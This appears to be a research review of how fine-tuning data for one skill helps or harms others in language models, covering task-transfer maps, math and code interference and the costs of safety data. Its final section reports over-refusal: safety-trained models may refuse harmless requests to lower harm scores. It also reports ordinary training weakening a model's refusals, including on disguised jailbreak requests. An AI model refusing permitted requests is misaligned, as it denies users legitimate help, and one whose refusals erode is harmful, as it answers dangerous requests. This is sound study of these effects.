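Earlier work had found asymmetry between separate datasets. In *TaskWeb*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 770 million parameters on one task and then on 1,000 examples of another, and compared the result with training on the second task alone. Their collection covers 22 tasks and about 25,000 such transfers. The effect had the same sign in both directions for only 97 of 210 task pairs, about as many as coin tosses would give, so knowing that A helps B was of almost no use in predicting whether B helps A.

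That count includes effects close to zero, whose sign can easily flip by chance. In Siboni and Rostami's results for Qwen3-32B, 10 of the 28 pairs had opposite signs, but only three remained after the interval check. Many of the reversals in *TaskWeb* may be noise too, although Kim and colleagues averaged over eight seeds and seven training setups.

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Training on code raised the model's GSM8K math score from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on math lowered its code score from 21.6% to 20.5%. With about 2,000 test items, the one-point drop in code could easily be chance. The reversal was stronger between math and product reviews labeled by sentiment. Training on the reviews raised the GSM8K score to 14.6%, while training on math lowered accuracy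 on the reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%.

Llama 3.2 3B was a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so these scores may partly reflect whether it learned to give a usable answer at all. Goat, an arithmetic dataset with short answers, raised GSM8K by 3.6 points, much less than the code data did. Krishna and colleagues point out that the code answers are closer in length to the GSM8K solutions, which supports the idea that the model carries over an answer style.

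In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages. Training on TruthfulQA raised accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, by 2.7 points, but training on Global-MMLU lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 0.1 points. Training on each of the other three tasks raised Global-MMLU accuracy by at least 2.5 points, while training on Global-MMLU hardly improved accuracy on them. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Global-MMLU had fewer training examples, and TruthfulQA was the only task whose loss covered the question as well as the answer.

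When the language stayed the same, the choice of target task explained 49% of the variation in these effects, and the choice of source task only 2%. So when two tasks affect each other differently, the main reason may be that one task's test score rises more easily than the other's.

### One task that cancels the rest

Critiques do the most damage in Siboni and Rostami's map. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Training on equal parts of all seven other types raised this only to 22%. Siboni and Rostami then used the map to choose a mixture, keeping only the sources with positive uncentered coefficients. This excluded critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, and accuracy rose to 34%.

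Most of the gain probably came from dropping critiques. A sampled mixture with every data type in the uniform mixture except critiques scored 32.1%. Each remaining type had 1,000 examples instead of 857, which is probably too small an increase to explain a ten-point gain.

Training on multi-hop questions in turn hurts accuracy on critiques. The uniform mixture raised that accuracy from 7% to only 8%, while a mixture without multi-hop questions and two other types raised it to 16%.

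Siboni and Rostami don't know what makes a task type interfere this strongly. Answer style may be involved, because a written answer counts as correct only if a separate text-comparison model rates it similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini. A model that found the right facts but presented them in the style of a critique could fail.

Siboni and Rostami checked for this by rescoring only the single-sentence answers. The multi-hop gains barely changed, falling from 11.9 to 11.4 points on Qwen3-32B and from 13.8 to 13.2 on Mistral, but Mistral's 8.6-point gain on critiques disappeared. After training on the uniform mixture, 94% of Mistral's critiques had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. This leaves few single-sentence critiques from the uniform run to compare, but much of the critique gain may come from the change of format.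 Another variant of the rule, which matches answers sentence by sentence, cut Mistral's multi-hop gain to 4.8 points.

### Why the number of tasks says little

Developers often train on every task they have data for, because several studies found that models improve as the number of training tasks grows. Siboni and Rostami prove that such results cannot justify adding every task. Suppose the number of tasks in the mixture, $d$, has an effect $\gamma$ of its own:

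$$y_T = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma d$$

Each included task adds one to $d$, so $d = \sum_S z_S$. If every $\beta_S$ rises by $c$ points and $\gamma$ falls by $c$ points, the predicted accuracy of any mixture of $d$ tasks gains $cd$ points and loses $cd$ points, so it stays the same. Therefore, if each task can have its own effect, we can't use any data to distinguish a bonus for the number of tasks from a higher average effect per task. The same argument works when tasks also interact.

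For example, suppose three tasks change accuracy by +4, +1 and −2 points, and their effects add up. The average gain rises with the number of tasks in the mixture, from 1 point for one task to 2 for two and 3 for all three, but the best mixture leaves out the third task and gains 5 points.

The rise of one point per task is the average of the three effects. In general, if each of $n$ tasks appears equally often at every mixture size, each task is in $d/n$ of the mixtures of size $d$. The average accuracy at that size is then $\mu_T + d\bar\beta$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average task effect. Siboni and Rostami's sample was not perfectly balanced, but the measured slopes and the average effects correlated at 0.90 across 12 combinations of model, corpus and target. On Qwen3-32B, each additional source raised accuracy on explanations by 2.9 points and lowered it on definitions by 0.8.

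If adding tasks improves accuracy, this therefore shows only that the average task in that collection helps. For mixtures left out of the fit, the identity of the tasks explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's accuracy, while the number of tasks alone explained 11%. For Mistral, the figures were 75% and less than 1%.

Kim and colleagues also found that training on a few well-chosen tasks can work better than training on all of them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 1, 3, 5, 10 or 21 tasks that their method ranked highest for each target. The average score rose from 54.3 with one task to 60.7 with five, then fell to 58.2 with all 21. Every task contributed 2,000 examples, so adding tasks did not reduce the data from the best ones. But more than half of the drop between five and 21 tasks comes from one of the 11 tests.

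### Predictions recorded before training

A formula can fit the runs used to build it and still fail on new ones, so before the test runs Siboni and Rostami recorded each selected mixture's predicted gain over the uniform one. They then trained both mixtures with three random seeds. Each cell below gives the predicted change in points, followed by the measured change.

| Model and corpus | Explanations | Multi-hop questions | Critiques |
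|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | +2.64, −0.90 | +9.92, +11.89 | +3.53, +7.96 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | +3.79, +2.49 | +14.86, +13.76 | +4.95, +8.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer research | +1.18, −0.95 | +2.68, +3.10 | No sources dropped |

The predictions were off by 2.31 points on average. Predicting no change would have been off by 6.20, and predicting the same number for every result would have been off by 4.80, even with the best number chosen afterward. A formula based only on the number of tasks did worst, at 9.31 points, because it predicted that the smaller mixtures would score lower. The map predicted the wrong sign twice, both times for explanations, where the measured changes were under a point and could be due to chance. The eight results share targets, models and data, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent tests.

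The map was also fairly stable across model sizes. The mixtures selected with the 32B model beat the uniform mixture in 11 of 12 tests on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by 4.4 points on average. Maps fitted separately at those sizes correlated with the 32B map at 0.76 to 0.92, and the Mistral map correlated with it at 0.88. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points on all six models, so this effect depends little on size, whereas Dong and colleagues found that mixing did more harm to their largest model.

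Dymkiewicz and colleagues found much less agreement between models. For each of nine models, they ranked the tasks that gained most from a given source, and the median rank correlation between models within a language was only 0.11. Most of the effects were small, so chance could easily change the order. In Siboni and Rostami's maps, a few very large effects probably account for much of the high correlation.

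Agreement was also weak when Siboni and Rostami changed the corpus to 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The new map had a correlation of 0.55 with the neuroscience map from the same model and 0.28 with the Mistral map. Critiques were again the worst source for multi-hop questions, but the chosen mixtures brought smaller gains or none. The abstracts provided far less training data and only a tenth as many test questions, so the weak agreement could come from the subject, noise or the smaller amount of data. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data. The results across models support this well, but the second corpus adds little evidence for it.

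### Similar tasks are not always helpful

Another common shortcut is to train on the tasks most similar to the target. Like the dot product of two gradients, a similarity score is the same in both directions. It also can't show that a similar task might do harm.

Siboni and Rostami tested choosing sources by similarity, comparing sample questions and answers from each source with the target's and keeping the closest sources. In four of eight cases, the resulting mixture included the source that hurt the target most. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, training on the four most similar sources scored 3.1 points lower than training on the sources chosen with the map. Adding the fifth most similar source, critiques, widened the gap to 12.9 points.

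Ranking the sources by how well each one worked alone did much better. When this method used the same number of sources as the map, it scored within 2.7 points of the map on all three written targets for both large models. It needs only one run per source, but it doesn't show how many sources to keep. On Mistral, keeping five sources instead of three for multi-hop questions put it 8.4 points behind the map. These comparisons use one run per mixture, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

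Krishna and colleagues also found that similarity between separate datasets did not reliably predict whether training on one would help with the other. MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, closely resembled their math data in both style and meaning, but training on it did not improve the GSM8K score. Training on the product reviews, which were very different from the math data in style, raised the score by 4.8 points.

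*Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) sets each task's share of the mixture according to how similar the training tasks are to one another. It reports that these mixtures often match or beat simple rules such as equal shares. With 25,000 examples, equal shares scored 35.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, while mixtures based on the paper's two similarity measures scored 41.0% and 34.5%. Differences on the other five tests were less than 3 points.

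This method builds one general mixture instead of choosing sources for a particular target. Similarity could help spread a budget over many kinds of task even if it doesn't show which ones help a given skill. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) develops the same approach and keeps 206 of 309 tasks in its mixture.

### From neuroscience questions to a general assistant

None of Siboni and Rostami's eight tasks is math, code, open conversation or safety, and all the training data for their main results come from one narrow field. Their mixtures leave out the target task's own data, whereas a general assistant is trained on data for every skill it needs. Including examples of the target task might prevent much of the harm that training on critiques does to performance on multi-hop questions. The formula also ignores the order of the examples, which they found can matter.

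An assistant is also trained for many skills at once, and dropping a source that harms one skill can remove data that another needs. In the eight tests, the selected mixtures scored 2.4 points lower on average than the uniform mixture on the other tasks.

The use of LoRA is another reason for caution, because recipes such as Tülu 3 update all the weights. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on part of their data. The average effects were almost the same, and the individual effects had a correlation of 0.83, but they had the same direction in only about two-thirds of cases. The share of scores that fell by at least a point also rose with the size of the LoRA matrices, from 3.8% for the smallest (rank 8) to 18.8% for the largest (rank 128). Siboni and Rostami used rank 16, so larger updates might have caused more interference than they measured.

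A team could fit a similar map for math, code, chat and safety data with modest compute. Siboni and Rostami's method needed only 24 sampled runs on Qwen3-32B to achieve 96% of the gain it got with the full sample. Those runs took about 22 GPU-hours, but larger datasets or full fine-tuning would take longer.

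## What math and code data do to each other and to chat

The evidence on transfer between math, code and chat data comes from separate studies of each pair and varies in quality. The largest losses occur when a model trains only on worked solutions to math problems. This can halve its average score on tests that don't need long reasoning, although some of that loss seems to come from the form of the answers and how the tests are graded.

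### Math training and tests outside math

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of four tests. The math group has MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), two years of AIME, and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group covers programming (LiveCodeBench), science, planning and medical exams. The non-reasoning group has IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), HaluEval (spotting made-up statements) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

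They compared each model with the one it started from. If training changes the score on test $b$ from $s_b$ to $s'_b$, the average relative gain over the $n_g$ tests in group $g$ is

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{b \in g} \left(\frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1\right)$$

The Transferability Index divides the gain in one of the other groups by the gain in math:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \cdot \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \cdot \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

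A non-reasoning index of 50 means that non-reasoning scores rose half as much as math scores in relative terms. If math scores rose, a negative index means that non-reasoning scores fell.

The paper lists transfer indices for 15 existing models. All nine SFT models have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six reinforcement learning models have a positive one. The SFT models transfer better to other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine have a positive index.

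However, seven of the SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions, whereas all the reinforcement learning models started from pretrained ones. Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0 on IFEval in its instruction-tuned version and 47.4 in its pretrained version, so the SFT models had more instruction-following ability to lose. Some of the SFT models also trained on code and science, so the audit doesn't isolate the effect of math.

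The index can also be nearly the same for models with very different losses. It is −6.7 for LIMO-32B, an SFT model trained on a small set of math solutions, and −6.8 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement learning model. But LIMO's IFEval score fell by only about 3 points, from 79.1 to 75.9, while DAPO's fell by 24, from 83.8 to 59.8. DAPO's index is close to zero because its math scores started low and rose to several times their original values, for example from 10.7 to 57.0 on AIME 2024. Both models are exceptions to the general pattern, since the SFT model kept most of its instruction following and the reinforcement learning model did not.

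### The same problems with two training methods

Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on the same 47,000 math problems. For two SFT runs, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, once with a long reasoning trace and once without, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. In the third run, the 14B model wrote its own solutions and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct ones.

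| Test | Before training | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Non-reasoning average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
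| Non-reasoning index | | −41.2 | −250.2 | +29.3 |

The index is six times worse for SFT without traces than with them, even though non-reasoning scores fell less without traces (by 45% on average, compared with 65%). This is because the index divides by the gain in math scores, which was only 18% without traces but 157% with them. In the reinforcement learning run, CoQA alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain on non-reasoning tests.

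The comparison shows that math problems don't necessarily damage other skills, because reinforcement learning on the same problems improved all four non-reasoning scores. It is weaker evidence that the training method made the difference, because the SFT runs used another model's answers, while the reinforcement learning run used the model's own, and the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). SFT on the model's own correct solutions, or at several lower learning rates, would help separate these causes.

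All three runs used only math data, which few developers of general assistants would do. Removing the math data from a broad mixture such as Tülu 3's hardly changed the other scores on average.

### How much of the loss is forgetting

Some of the loss may come from how answers are graded. Huan and colleagues also tested the official Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Without a trace, it scored 90.5 on IFEval and 70.7 on HaluEval. With one, it scored 42.9 and 5.5. Forgetting can't explain these gaps, since the weights are the same in both modes.

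The scores are probably low because the graders treated the trace as part of the answer. A trace of several thousand words will almost certainly break a rule against commas or a limit on length, even if the final answer obeys it. The paper's account of its scoring doesn't mention removing traces. The SFT model with traces scored about as low as the official model in thinking mode on IFEval, HaluEval and CoQA, so its scores on those tests are poor evidence of lost ability. MC-TACO is different, since the official model still scored 66.1 with a trace and the SFT model only 38.2.

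Grading is a less convincing explanation for the model trained without traces, which scored just as badly on IFEval and almost as badly on HaluEval. That model may have lost some ability to follow instructions, or it may have answered everything in the style of a math solution.

The paper gives an example of a carried-over style ruining an answer. The prompt asks for a resignation email and requires the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The reinforcement learning model did both. An SFT model began with "Okay, so I need to write an email," repeated the same reasoning for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

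### Drift in hidden states and output tokens

Huan and colleagues measured how training changed the models internally by comparing their hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer, on the same queries before and after training. They reduced the hidden states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, averaged them over the layers and measured how far their center had moved.

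| Model | Math | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the model's internal structure better than SFT. The table supports this for math. On non-reasoning tests, however, the reinforcement learning model drifted almost as far as the SFT model with traces, yet scored 32 points higher. The SFT model without traces drifted three times as far as the one with traces, yet scored 8 points higher. This kind of drift is therefore a poor predictor of lost ability.

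The difference is clearer in the output tokens. The team measured how far each model's token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For SFT without traces, the divergence was 0.283 on IFEval and 0.372 on MATH-500. For reinforcement learning, it was 0.019 and 0.084.

They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token the trained model wrote. The average rank differed by 10.6 places for SFT without traces and by 0.98 for reinforcement learning. In the email example, the ranks of 158 tokens changed in the SFT answer and 14 in the reinforcement learning answer. Many of the 158 were words typical of reasoning traces, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively," which again suggests that the model had carried over an answer style. Some of the difference is expected, because SFT here teaches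 a model to imitate another model's text, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers it can already produce.

### Separating the topic from the length of the answer

Reasoning traces for math differ from ordinary chat data in topic and length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about length. Its test, MathIF, has 420 math prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the prompts.

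They first fine-tuned four pretrained Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 math traces written by QwQ-32B. The general 7B model met all the constraints in 67 prompts before SFT and 33 afterward. Reinforcement learning on problems from the same dataset, without the traces, lowered the number from 67 to 44. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer kept it at 61. The other three models met all the constraints in at most 42 prompts before SFT and in six to nine fewer afterward, a drop that could easily be chance.

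Fu and colleagues varied response length while keeping the topic and method fixed. They continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same math data and four different response-length limits. Responses over the limit earned no reward.

| Length limit (tokens) | All constraints met (%) | Math average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
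| 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The model trained with the shortest limit met all the constraints in 80 prompts, compared with 60 for the longest. This fits the idea that longer answers weaken instruction following, but the difference is modest and the two middle values are almost the same. A short limit also prevents the model from earning rewards on problems that need long solutions, so the models may have differed in what they learned as well as in answer length.

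Two further experiments left the model's weights unchanged. In the first, Fu and colleagues made the same model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The share of individual constraints it met fell steadily as they increased the number of these extensions from two to eight. In the second, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. This raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B met all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its math accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had failed to follow before, so at least part of the problem is how it uses the prompt after a long trace. But a reminder might also help after a short trace, so this doesn't prove that distance from the prompt is the cause.

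Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because Huan and colleagues found the same fall on IFEval after SFT without traces. The math topic probably isn't either. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 232,000 examples that also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, its IFEval score fell even further, to 31.7. Reinforcement learning on the same collection gave a score of 72.0. Longer training on the larger SFT dataset may explain the extra drop, but the wider range of subjects didn't protect instruction following. Data that teach instruction following directly seem to help more, since adding persona instructions to the Olmo 3 reasoning mixture nearly doubled the IFEval score.

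### From code to math and general reasoning

In an early test, code data helped general reasoning less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, and its effects in fine-tuning differed between reasoning tasks. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared instruction data with and without code on PanGu models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the results give only limited support to many developers' expectation that code data improves reasoning because programs are precise and proceed step by step.

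In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with five model families of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the total at 120,000 examples and compared training on natural language only, code only and an equal mixture. The code-only and mixed models generally matched or beat the language-only models on language, math and code tests, most consistently on writing code. Replacing half the natural-language examples with code therefore did little harm on those tests.

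The result may depend partly on where the answers came from. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the code answers in ten programming languages, while the natural-language examples came from an existing collection, OpenHermes 2.5. Some of the benefit of code could come from better or more uniform answers. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-4o-mini had also written the natural-language answers.

Waheed and colleagues altered the code answers and trained new models on each version to find out which properties of code matter. Disrupting the code's structure did more harm than changing its meaning, especially on math and code tests. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. Code with deliberately misleading comments also remained competitive, so an example doesn't seem to need to be entirely correct to help. Python helped more with reasoning in natural language, while Java and Rust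 helped more with math.

*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) also finds that the choice of code matters. It splits code data by number of lines or by cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) and compares models trained on each part with a model trained on text without code. Training on code often improved average accuracy on six reasoning tests, but the gain varied between models and tests, even with code from datasets that earlier work had found helpful.

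The starting model may explain some of the disagreement over whether code data improves math. Fine-tuning on code alone nearly doubled the GSM8K score of the pretrained Llama model that Krishna and colleagues used, but code brought no clear gain in math when the Olmo 3 team added it to a mixture that already contained general instructions. Code may help a pretrained model mainly by teaching it to write out a full solution, which a model trained on other instruction data has already learned.

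### Whether math and code compete

*A Comprehensive Approach to Instruction Tuning for Qwen2.5* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, *Computers*, 2025) reports "near-linear competition" between code and math and almost no interference from tool-use data, which teach a model to call other software. The team fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mixture experiments appear to use the 7B model, judging by its MMLU scores. Each mixture had 100,000 general examples. The team varied one of code, math and tool use from zero to 20,000 examples and kept the other two at 10,000 each, so any losses can't come from displaced examples.

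| Data varied | Test | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GSM8K | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 78.9 |
| Code | MATH | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| Code | HumanEval | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Math | GSM8K | 84.5 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Math | MATH | 47.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
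| Math | HumanEval | 81.7 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 |

The MATH score is the most convincing sign of competition. It never rises as code increases, and it ends 2.7 points lower. The effect of math on code is less clear. The HumanEval score falls by 5.5 points, or nine problems, but not steadily.

The study's repeated runs give reason to doubt that math and code data caused these losses. In three separate experiments, the team trained models on 100,000 general examples and 10,000 of each other kind, and the models got 132, 128 and 123 correct answers on HumanEval. That nine-answer range is as large as the loss attributed to math data. The MATH score was 46.9 in one of these experiments and 44.4 in another, a difference nearly as large as the loss attributed to code. The experiments may have used different training settings, but the paper doesn't explain the gaps.

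More math data didn't improve math either. The GSM8K score was highest with no math data and dropped by 4 points with the first 2,000 examples. The pretrained model may already have been better at these problems than the data could make it. If so, we can't learn much from the experiment about mixtures in which math data are useful. Tool-use data hardly affected math or code, but the tool-use score also fell, from 85.9 to 84.1, although the paper's text reports a 15.7% improvement. The tool-use data may not have interfered with other skills because the model learned so little from them.

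Gu and colleagues measure how one kind of data affects another skill with a Cross-Impact Coefficient, the relative change in the skill's score divided by the relative change in the amount of data. They define negative values as competition but report code's competition with math as positive, at 0.27 per 10,000 examples. Applying their formula to the increase from 10,000 to 20,000 code examples gives about −0.025 on GSM8K and −0.019 on MATH, roughly a tenth of the reported size. For math's effect on code, they report 0.55 in the text and 0.25 in the table.

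They also define a Conflict Rate for a change meant to improve a target skill $j$:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \max(0,\, M_i^{\text{base}} - M_i^{\text{new}})/M_i^{\text{base}}}{(M_j^{\text{new}} - M_j^{\text{base}})/M_j^{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $M$ is a test score before or after the change. The formula divides the sum of the relative losses on other skills by the relative gain on the target, and a rate above 100% counts as severe conflict. Like the Transferability Index, the rate becomes very large when the target barely improves. The units are also inconsistent. The paper reports a rate of 1.18% for a data selection method that favored code, but its scores give about 116%, so the printed number is probably a ratio. If so, a conflict that looks negligible is severe by the paper's standard. The direction of code's effect on MATH is plausible, but these coefficients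 and rates are too unreliable for planning a mixture.

Other studies don't show a consistent conflict between math and code. Jung and Jung found that the two helped each other, and removing the math data from Tülu 3 barely changed HumanEval. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on math with traces lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 40.6. Among the existing models they tested, the math-trained LIMO-32B gained almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench. The S1.1 reasoning models gained 9 points at 32 billion parameters but lost 22 at 7 billion. So similar training data can improve coding in one model and worsen it in another.

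Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with far more training in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. To teach models to predict a program's output without running it, they recorded how real programs ran and had Qwen3-32B turn the records into step-by-step explanations in ordinary language. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 65 billion tokens, either from a regular mixture of math, code and instruction data or from one that also included the explanations. Both mixtures had the same total number of tokens, so the explanations displaced some of the regular data.

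| Model and mixture | CruxEval output prediction (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, regular | 48.5 | 65.2 | 84.2 | 51.8 |
| 7B, with explanations | 75.5 | 65.9 | 82.6 | 52.8 |
| 3B, regular | 37.5 | 54.3 | 74.8 | 39.8 |
| 3B, with explanations | 68.0 | 53.7 | 72.9 | 40.6 |

Training on the explanations made the models much better at predicting program outputs but hardly changed their math scores. On GSM8K, the 7B model solved 21 fewer problems and the 3B model 25 fewer, while on MATH-500 they solved five and four more. Differences of this size could be chance, though GSM8K scores fell for both models. The paper doesn't report what share of the tokens the explanations made up, so it's unclear how much math data they displaced. Still, practice in following a program step by step greatly improved one coding skill without producing a general gain or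 a large loss in math.

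## What safety data costs and what it leaves unchanged

Safety data can lower a model's scores on math, code and other skills, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests. Data for other skills can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Each of these three effects needs its own test, but few studies measure them all. Findings vary most on how much safety data lowers other scores. Removing the safety data from Tülu 3 hardly changed its other scores, but a short round of safety training roughly halved the accuracy of one reasoning model.

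### What 1,000 refusals did to a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that had learned from example traces to reason at length before answering. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples, without any math or other reasoning data, and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed reasoning trace followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about the request before the response.

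In the safety test, each model answered 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a second model, trained to detect harmful text, classified as harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
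| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal left the model worse on all three tests than Qwen had been before it was trained to write long traces. SafeChain lowered scores much less, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point fall after SafeChain represents three problems, yet it accounts for almost half of the fall in the average. Without AIME, the average falls by 33.0 points after DirectRefusal and 5.6 after SafeChain, so the large loss after DirectRefusal doesn't depend on AIME.

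The harmful score of 0.8 may overstate how safe the model became. The questions in DirectRefusal come from the same BeaverTails collection as the test questions, and Huang and colleagues didn't check whether the model still answered harmless requests. Their example of a harmful question asks for "the f word" in Spanish. Many users would consider that harmless, but a model can lower its harmful score by refusing questions like it.

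Huang and colleagues also trained two other reasoning models, testing only GPQA and the harmful score. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA by about 15 points in both. SafeChain lowered it by 8 points in LIMO-32B, whose harmful score did not improve (29.5 before and 30.5 after). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA by only one point. They suggest that this model lost little because the SafeChain answers, which a larger DeepSeek model had written, resembled its own.

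The DeepSeek model may also have lost little because safety training had little effect on it, since its harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) found a similarly weak effect when comparing safety methods. SafeChain averaged 59.3% on two safety tests, compared with 51.7% for a DeepSeek model without safety training.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with the original paper, repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B. The GPQA score after training was 35.4, the same as in the original paper. But MATH-500 fell by only 18 points, from 92.6 to 74.4, compared with 43 points in the original. The two papers give the same learning rate and number of passes, so the difference may come from how they ran the tests. There is good evidence that training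 on these refusals damages reasoning, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

### How other training weakens refusals

Reasoning training made the Qwen model much less safe, raising its harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4 in s1.1-32B. The other two reasoning models scored 50.7 and 29.5. Huang and colleagues note that the models with higher GPQA scores also gave more harmful answers, but three models are too few to establish a link.

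Xie and colleagues found a similar loss in s1.1-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version. In one test of direct harmful requests, the original Qwen model responded safely to 97% and s1.1-7B to 28%. On WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised, the rate fell less, from 56.8% to 48.8%, because the original model had already often failed to recognize such requests.

Researchers already knew that harmless data can have this effect. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Qi and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a model can quickly lose its safety when later fine-tuning includes little or no safety data. More recently, Zhang and colleagues' math training weakened Llama's refusals.

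Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the composition of a mixture matters by fine-tuning pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 10,000 examples of safety data, general data or an equal mix of both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers for one set of runs, and the model being trained wrote its own for the other. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests, and the average score on seven general tests.

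| Model and source of answers | Harmful: safety only | Harmful: half and half | Harmful: general only | General: safety only | General: half and half | General: general only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Claude | 8.0 | 17.2 | 37.3 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| 1.7B, own | 18.7 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 4B, Claude | 26.8 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| 4B, own | 9.9 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
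| 8B, Claude | 7.0 | 10.5 | 20.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| 8B, own | 9.2 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 72.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 |

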